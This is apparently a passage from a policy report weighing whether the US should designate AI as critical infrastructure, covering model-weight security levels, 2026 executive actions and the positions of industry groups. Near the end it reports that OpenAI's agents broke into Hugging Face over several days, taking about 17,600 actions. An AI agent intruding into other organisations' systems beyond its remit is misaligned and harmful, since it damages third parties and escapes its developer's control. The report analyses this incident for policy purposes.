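The Environmental Protection Agency, the lead agency for water, tried to impose cybersecurity checks on a weaker legal basis. In March 2023 it told states to examine cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, and although water was already a designated sector, a federal appeals court suspended the policy in July and the agency withdrew it in October.

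### What an AI security law would have to contain

Judging by the grid and pipeline laws, Congress would have to settle at least these points for AI:

- which developers the law covers, and whether it also covers the data centres they rent;
- which agency gives the orders, and whether it needs an emergency to do so;
- what the agency can order, such as deleting spare copies of weights or cutting a system off from the internet;
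- whether inspectors can enter buildings, examine records and test a laboratory's defences;
- what the penalties are, and how a company can challenge an order;
- who pays for expensive measures;
- how the government protects the secrets its inspectors see.

A law modelled only on section 215A would be of limited use against the theft of model weights. It would let officials disconnect a system during an attack, but a skilled thief might copy the weights before anyone declared an emergency. Protecting weights takes months or years of preparation, so an AI law would also need permanent standards and regular inspections.

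*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed placing government auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the inspectors who work full-time at nuclear plants. The auditors would have privileged access to security information. The government would also make sure that a company had suitable protections before the company developed a sufficiently capable model. Auditors might notice carelessness that a company would leave out of a written report. But they would also know a lot about the company's defences, which would make them attractive targets for foreign spies.

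Americans for Responsible Innovation asks the President for designation and Congress for enforceable security standards. Even the leading supporters of an AI sector therefore seem to accept that designation alone would not be enough.

### How secure should model weights be?

The best-known standard comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 RAND study that identified 38 ways to attack them. Sella Nevo and his co-authors defined five security levels, based on the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop:

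1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal gangs and insiders;
4. ordinary operations by the most capable foreign cyber agencies;
5. those agencies' highest-priority operations.

An attack at the fifth level could involve about 1,000 experts, several years of work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The difference between the fourth and fifth levels depends largely on how much a foreign government wants a particular model. A laboratory could therefore need better security simply because its latest model is more valuable.

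RAND recommended some measures that laboratories could take quickly, such as keeping weights on a few closely controlled systems and reducing the number of staff with access to them. Other measures would need years of development, including isolated networks for training and hardware that lets a model answer questions without ever releasing its weights.

Another measure is to limit how fast data can leave the system. This could stop thieves from copying a model's weights quickly without blocking its answers to customers, because the weights are far larger than most answers. If the weights took up one terabyte, copying them at one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days, which would give security staff time to notice. A busy service would be harder to protect this way because it would need a higher limit.

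Attackers may not need to break into the network. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that spies can work out secrets such as encryption keys by measuring a data centre's sound and power use. Defending against this involves the design of buildings and chips, so a laboratory that rents its computers cannot do it alone.

### What would the highest level take?

By 2025 researchers were working on how to reach the fifth level. That August, Nevo published the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. In September, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a report on data centre security. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites that report to support its proposal for DARPA grants.

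In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first, and better sharing of threats and incidents second. Joint public and private investment came sixth, methods for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

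RAND had recommended similar hardware two years earlier, so the hardware's place on the list suggests that laboratories still lacked a satisfactory version. Gekker and colleagues also concluded that laboratories face threats from foreign states that no company can deal with alone. They want the government to share classified intelligence, help vet staff, and invest in protections that companies cannot justify commercially.

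The ranking reflects the opinions of a small group and does not measure how much each step would reduce theft. Gekker and some co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI laboratories and could profit from several of the recommendations. The paper discloses this conflict, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The case for federal help is still plausible, because a company has little commercial reason to defend itself against a billion-dollar attack when much of the harm would fall on the rest of the country.

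Designation would supply only a small part of this help. A lead agency could improve information sharing and arrange security clearances for some staff. It could not pay for new hardware unless Congress provided the money, and sponsoring a few clearances would not be enough to vet a laboratory's researchers for ties to foreign governments. Deterrence depends on whether the President is willing to impose sanctions or retaliate. NIST can write voluntary auditing methods without a new sector, but requiring laboratories to accept audits would take a law or a contract.

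### The voluntary route of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2, 2026, and a national security memorandum on AI three days later. He did not designate AI as critical infrastructure in either document.

The order's text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. This label has nothing to do with critical infrastructure designation. The order gave agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for developers, who could:

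- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, earlier drafts had allowed 90 days. The final order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed voluntarily, in August 2024, to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute test their models before release.

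These tests measure what a model can do to other people's computers, not how well its developer guards it. A laboratory could have weak security even if the NSA found its model's abilities worrying. Sharing a model early also gives attackers more people and systems to target, so the order requires protections against leaks and disloyal insiders. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists questions the order left open, including how agencies would choose trusted partners and handle liability.

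The memorandum does more to protect the laboratories themselves. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats;
- joint exercises in which experts attack AI systems to find weaknesses;
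- help with vetting staff;
- security research that companies cannot do alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like that given to the Defense Industrial Base.

A laboratory could therefore receive some of the benefits of a designated sector without belonging to one. The offer also matches several needs that Gekker and colleagues identified, including intelligence, vetting and joint investment.

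The Department of Homeland Security is not among the agencies that President Trump told to build these partnerships. If he later created an AI sector and put CISA in charge, the agency would have to work within arrangements that the NSA and others already ran.

The memorandum does not guarantee any of this help. The partnerships depend on available funding, companies have no enforceable right to them, and a careless laboratory can decline them. A later president could also replace the memorandum, as President Trump did with President Biden's memorandum on AI.

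The government has more control over laboratories that want its business. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* reports that in May 2026 the Department of War reached agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks. Under the memorandum, agencies must use contracts or other means to prevent suppliers from disabling or changing, without approval, AI systems that the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

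The memorandum also orders a joint strategy on basic AI security practices for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Officials could write those practices into contracts, which would probably be the quickest way to bind a frontier developer without a new law. These terms would apply only to suppliers, so a laboratory that turned down government work, or lost it in a dispute like Anthropic's, would not have to follow them, even if its weights were just as valuable to a foreign state.

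## Who supports designation, who resists it, and why?

Designation has a few open supporters, mainly advocacy groups and people who used to work on infrastructure security. There appears to be no organised campaign against it. Resistance is mostly indirect. Industry groups object to burdens that might come with the label, and the Trump administration keeps choosing voluntary arrangements.

The companies that would be designated have said little about it. Anthropic once suggested a designation for frontier laboratories, while OpenAI did not mention the subject in two major policy statements in 2026.

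| Party | Position on designation itself |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Suggested a subsector of IT for frontier laboratories |
| OpenAI | None in its June or September 2026 policy statements |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta | Unclear |
| USTelecom | Sees a benefit in a separate council for data centres |
| IT-ISAC | Took no position on a data centre sector |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Wants a sector for the whole AI industry |
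| American Security Project | Wants a sector for AI data centres |
| Matt Hayden and Bob Kolasky, former officials | Expect frontier developers to be covered eventually |
| Rep. Andy Ogles | Questions the current structure, but has not proposed an AI sector |
| Trump administration | Has not designated AI |

### AI developers

The clearest statement from a developer is Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a 2023 post that was still online in August 2026. Anthropic wrote that frontier laboratories should cooperate with the government the way companies in critical infrastructure sectors such as finance do. It gave a "special sub-sector" of IT as an example of how to arrange this, and expected designation to help companies share information.

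This was a brief suggestion rather than a plan. Anthropic made it before its dispute with the Pentagon and may no longer hold this view, even though the post is still online. But Anthropic wasn't trying to avoid security requirements, since the same post supported putting them in government contracts with cloud companies. That would affect much of the AI industry because so many laboratories rent computers from those companies.

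OpenAI has written much more about regulating AI than about protecting AI companies. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported more sharing of cybersecurity information and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules. Neither document mentions designating AI as critical infrastructure, so OpenAI does not belong with the supporters or the opponents.

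OpenAI would rather have CAISI, a civilian body, oversee the safety of frontier models than the National Security Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). But OpenAI could want CAISI to test its models and still accept CISA's help in keeping out spies, since these are different jobs.

Google, Microsoft and Meta's positions on designation are unclear. Microsoft and Amazon have seats on the IT sector's council, but a member could either want a separate AI sector or think the existing one is enough. No AI developer or cloud company testified at the House hearing on data centres in April 2026.

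### Industry groups and existing sectors

The witnesses at that hearing came from a think tank and three industry bodies. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, who also chairs the communications sector's council, saw a benefit in a council for data centres. But he asked Congress in his written testimony to align existing powers over technology supply chains rather than add "new, overlapping requirements". He seems to favour the cooperative side of designation and to be wary of the requirements that might come with it.

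Samuel Visner, who chairs the board of the space industry's information-sharing centre, told the subcommittee that treating data centres as critical infrastructure was "absolutely necessary", CyberScoop reported. Visner's (2026) written testimony was about space systems, and in it he declined to recommend how the government should organise their security.

Scott Algeier of IT-ISAC wanted better cooperation within the existing sectors. He proposed that CISA assign analysts to particular sectors, perhaps with one analyst covering IT, communications and space. He also listed AI among the parts of the industry his members come from, but did not name any companies.

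Security companies are more willing to support designation, but they often add conditions. Doc McConnell of Finite State told ClearanceJobs that the label might not solve the problem and that the government would need to follow it with plans and resources. These companies also have a commercial interest in designation, since new security expectations would bring them customers.

### Former officials and Congress

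Hayden and Kolasky, the former DHS officials, both told CyberScoop that they expect frontier developers to be covered eventually, but neither said the government should create an AI sector now. Kolasky has argued elsewhere that the critical infrastructure label already covers too much.

Kolasky also stressed the work of finding out how existing sectors use AI and making them more resilient, which would still be needed after designation. Dave Wulf, another former DHS official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* that AI also depends on these sectors. An attack on a water system or a substation, he said, could disable a data centre and with it AI services that other sectors rely on. This risk supports protecting utilities at least as much as it supports designating AI developers.

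Members of Congress have mostly asked questions. At the April hearing, Reps. Vince Fong, a Republican, and LaMonica McIver, a Democrat, asked witnesses about federal protection for data centres. A bill introduced a week later would require a strategy for defending them. Congress Docket's *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. Members of both parties are interested, but more in data centres than in the companies that train models.

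### Why the administration prefers voluntary arrangements

President Trump did not designate AI as critical infrastructure in either his June 2026 order on frontier models or the memorandum that followed. In July the White House instead launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which draws on models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to S&P Global (2026). The clearinghouse helps infrastructure companies but does not settle whether AI developers are also critical infrastructure.

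The best example of this approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on September 29 with the heads of six technology companies. NDTV Profit named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It reported that the accord was voluntary and had no legal force, although the President called it "morally binding". According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

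Companies that sign the accord agree to supervise themselves, whereas designation would require a federal agency to study the industry's risks and help its members. A company could want both, so signing the accord doesn't show whether it supports designation.

The voluntary route has practical advantages for the administration because it needs no vote in Congress and no decision about which agency leads. It can also move quickly. Companies are more likely to take part if they can leave, but this is also a weakness because careless companies can leave too.

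In its press release *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure* (Justice), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to relying solely on voluntary measures by companies. The group argues in its report that a laboratory's own protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". An external auditor might find weak security inside a laboratory, but would not warn it that a foreign intelligence service was planning an attack.

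At least one signatory, OpenAI, also wants more than a voluntary system. Three weeks before the accord, Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI wants a law on AI safety, but has not said that the law should include designation.

### Would the label lead to regulation?

This fear is reasonable. Designation creates no regulatory power, but both main proposals combine it with security standards, so a company that accepts designation in return for help may be taking a step towards regulation.

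Supporters usually answer that designation has a purpose other than regulation. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies described his proposed space sector as "not about regulating the industry". But he also asked Congress not to give NASA a regulatory role when making it the sector's lead agency, evidently because he thought a promise was not enough. Congress could put the same limit in a law on AI, although a later Congress could remove it.

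Staying outside the sectors would not remove the risk either, because the classified tests in the June order do not depend on designation. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, warned that those tests could turn into a licensing system in practice, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

The objection also matters less to a developer that already wants binding rules, and OpenAI is asking for them. The company may still care a great deal about which agency writes the rules and whether they replace state laws.

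### Would companies have to report everything twice?

Industry groups have complained about overlapping rules for years. Algeier told Congress that CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule was too broad and would bring the agency more reports than it could process. AI developers also face state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to build on laws in California, New York and Illinois, an approach that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup* calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal law, once one exists, to override state laws on the same risks.

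Data centres currently fall under several sectors with different lead agencies. The American Security Project argues that designating them as a sector of their own would reduce this overlap and produce more consistent rules.

The communications industry's experience is a good reason to doubt this. Communications has long been a designated sector with one lead department, yet Mayer listed five federal bodies with overlapping powers over its technology supply chain, including the Federal Communications Commission and the Department of War. A President can tell federal departments to coordinate, but naming a lead agency does not cancel a state law or an independent commission's rules.

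Designation would add few reports for the large laboratories, because CISA's proposed rule would cover them anyway. Both sides exaggerate its effect, since it is unlikely to double the paperwork or, without a new law, to reduce it.

### Would developers have to reveal their secrets?

Designation would not force a laboratory to show CISA its security plans, so the worry is more about what happens to information a company gives voluntarily. Algeier asked who would share sensitive security details if the public could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Existing legal protections address much of this concern, provided Congress keeps renewing the 2015 information-sharing law.

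Trust in the government is harder to create by statute. In August 2026 a federal court ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The court found that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for insisting on limits to the military use of its models (Faegre Drinker, 2026). That label had a different legal basis from critical infrastructure designation, and a different department applied it. Still, a company that has been through such a dispute might hesitate to give any federal agency a list of its weaknesses.

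Developers can also take some reassurance from the court's decision, which showed that a developer can challenge the government and win. A laboratory that sells to the military or lets agencies test its models already shares a good deal with the government, so designation would only add a little to an existing risk.

### Would designation favour the largest companies?

Incumbents could benefit if they dominated a new council and helped draft standards that only they could afford to meet. They would also be the most likely to get priority as systemically important entities. A small rival might then face higher costs while its larger competitors received classified briefings.

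How likely this is depends on who sits on the council and what officials do with its advice. CISA's director now has the final say over membership, which may allow small companies to join. Algeier's testimony suggests that industry often has less influence than outsiders assume. He complained that officials tend to write a policy and then give companies little time to comment. The American Security Project blames the current complicated rules for concentrating the data centre market, because large companies cope with them more easily.

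Small developers have more reason to worry about how the government defines the sector. A ten-person startup would meet the "primary purpose" test from Americans for Responsible Innovation more easily than Google as a whole would, unless officials later excluded the startup.

Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, would need different treatment. Rules against theft make little sense for weights that are already public, and a duty to keep weights secret would end the business. These developers could still need help against tampering, since an attacker who altered the published files could affect everyone who downloaded them.

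Lehane proposes that safety rules apply only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, and warns against turning frontier safety policy into "open-weights policy by another name". He was writing about regulation in general, but the same limit would work for designation. This limit would answer most objections from smaller companies, but it would also make the sector more obviously an exclusive group of the largest ones.

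### Can CISA afford another sector?

This objection has the most evidence behind it. According to Montgomery, the President's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut CISA's funding by another $707 million. The part of the agency that works with industry would lose $58 million, or 65 percent. Before its recent hiring, CISA reported that 40 percent of positions in key areas were vacant.

The shortage has already affected CISA's work on data centres. The agency was studying how they depend on other infrastructure and wanted to meet IT-ISAC's existing group for data centre companies. Algeier testified that the meetings had not taken place because the staff doing the work were furloughed during government shutdowns. Creating a new sector would not have kept those staff at work.

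Some supporters accept this point. The American Security Project wants more money and staff for CISA along with the data centre sector it proposes, and Montgomery wants Congress to reject the proposed cuts. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in ClearanceJobs that "policymakers trade substance for ceremony" if CISA loses capacity while data centres become more important.

CISA's duties to existing sectors have not protected it from cuts, so an AI sector would probably compete with water and communications for the same staff. The best counterargument is that a formal duty to the AI industry might make it easier for a lead agency to ask for money, which may be true over several years.

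### What supporters expect to gain

#### Priority help

The largest AI laboratories need CISA's basic services the least, and giving them priority could delay help for a small water company that cannot protect itself.

Much of the industry seems more interested in getting help from AI laboratories than in seeing the laboratories get help. In August 2026, more than 100 technology, cybersecurity and financial companies signed an open letter on AI-enabled attacks that asked governments, laboratories and security vendors to give infrastructure operators more access to defensive AI models and threat intelligence, according to IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026). In Axios's *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), Tatyana Bolton, who leads an industry cybersecurity group, similarly said that the White House's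 cyber office should help infrastructure organisations that lack the means to defend themselves.

#### Intelligence

Designation probably appeals to large developers mainly because it could give them intelligence about foreign states. Existing programmes show that officials can supply it. Mayer credits one such programme, the Enduring Security Framework, with giving communications companies access to high-level threat information that led to better protection for 5G networks.

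Being in a sector does not guarantee useful intelligence, though. IT-ISAC belongs to CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which exists to bring companies and officials together on cyber threats. Algeier called the collaborative a "missed opportunity", saying it sent helpful alerts but had never included his organisation in joint work with other sectors. His proposal to assign analysts to particular industries would address this problem more directly than a new sector, and CISA could include AI developers in that arrangement now.

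#### A single federal contact

Naming a lead agency would answer Ogles's complaint about unclear responsibility for data centres, and it would be most valuable in an emergency.

A single contact could usefully guide developers through the government but could not settle every dispute between agencies. Authority would still be divided, and the five bodies on Mayer's list, for example, would keep their powers.

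#### Deterrence

Montgomery argues that designating space systems as critical infrastructure would signal to adversaries that the US government considers them essential and will defend them. Supporters of designating AI could make the same argument about model weights and data centres.

His own testimony contains strong evidence against relying on such a signal. Chinese state hackers got into energy, water and transport networks, and a separate Chinese campaign compromised at least nine telecommunications companies, even though all four sectors were already designated. Designation may have discouraged other attacks that nobody knows about, but it did not stop a capable state that wanted access.

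In SC Media, Travis Rosiek of the data security company Rubrik supports designation, mainly because he thinks it should help organisations recover quickly after an attack. Rubrik sells recovery products, so he has a commercial reason to stress this. He also says that AI agents are "unbothered by traditional military deterrence", which is true of the software, though a government that deploys such agents can still fear retaliation.

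### Did the summer's incidents change anyone's position?

The public debate became more urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but no major company or official appears to have switched sides on designation because of the break-in.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had probably settled on its main argument before the attack, although it published its report a few weeks afterward, on August 6. The report cites web pages that the group consulted on June 22, and it bases its case on the Mythos model, attacks on data centres and the spread of AI through the economy.

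Rosiek's column links the Hugging Face attack to designation most directly. He cites the attack, in which the agents took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, as evidence that the government should designate AI as critical infrastructure now. He doesn't say whether he held a different view before the attack.

The incident is also an awkward argument for designation, because the developer's own system did the harm and designation is mainly meant to protect companies from attackers. Designation could give officials a regular contact at the laboratory, but it would not make the laboratory contain its agents.

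OpenAI's views on regulation have changed. In March 2025 it proposed that companies voluntarily let the federal government review their models in return for protection from liability and from state rules, according to Insurance Journal (2025). By June 2026, before the attack, it wanted Congress to require federal tests of the most capable models. In September it went further and endorsed some California bills it had not supported before. Lehane attributed this to the recent jump in what AI models could do.

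He also called for a duty to notify the victims when a model under development or testing gets past another organisation's security and reaches its protected systems or data. CIRCIA might not require this, and designation would not add the requirement. OpenAI therefore responded to the summer's events by asking for new duties on developers, which Congress or a state could impose without designating AI a critical infrastructure sector.

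In December, representatives of OpenAI, Comcast, the AI developer Reflection AI and the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology discussed catastrophic risks from AI at a Washington event. In *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*, Keith (2026) reported that experts there wanted AI developers and infrastructure companies to cooperate more closely, but she did not mention designation.
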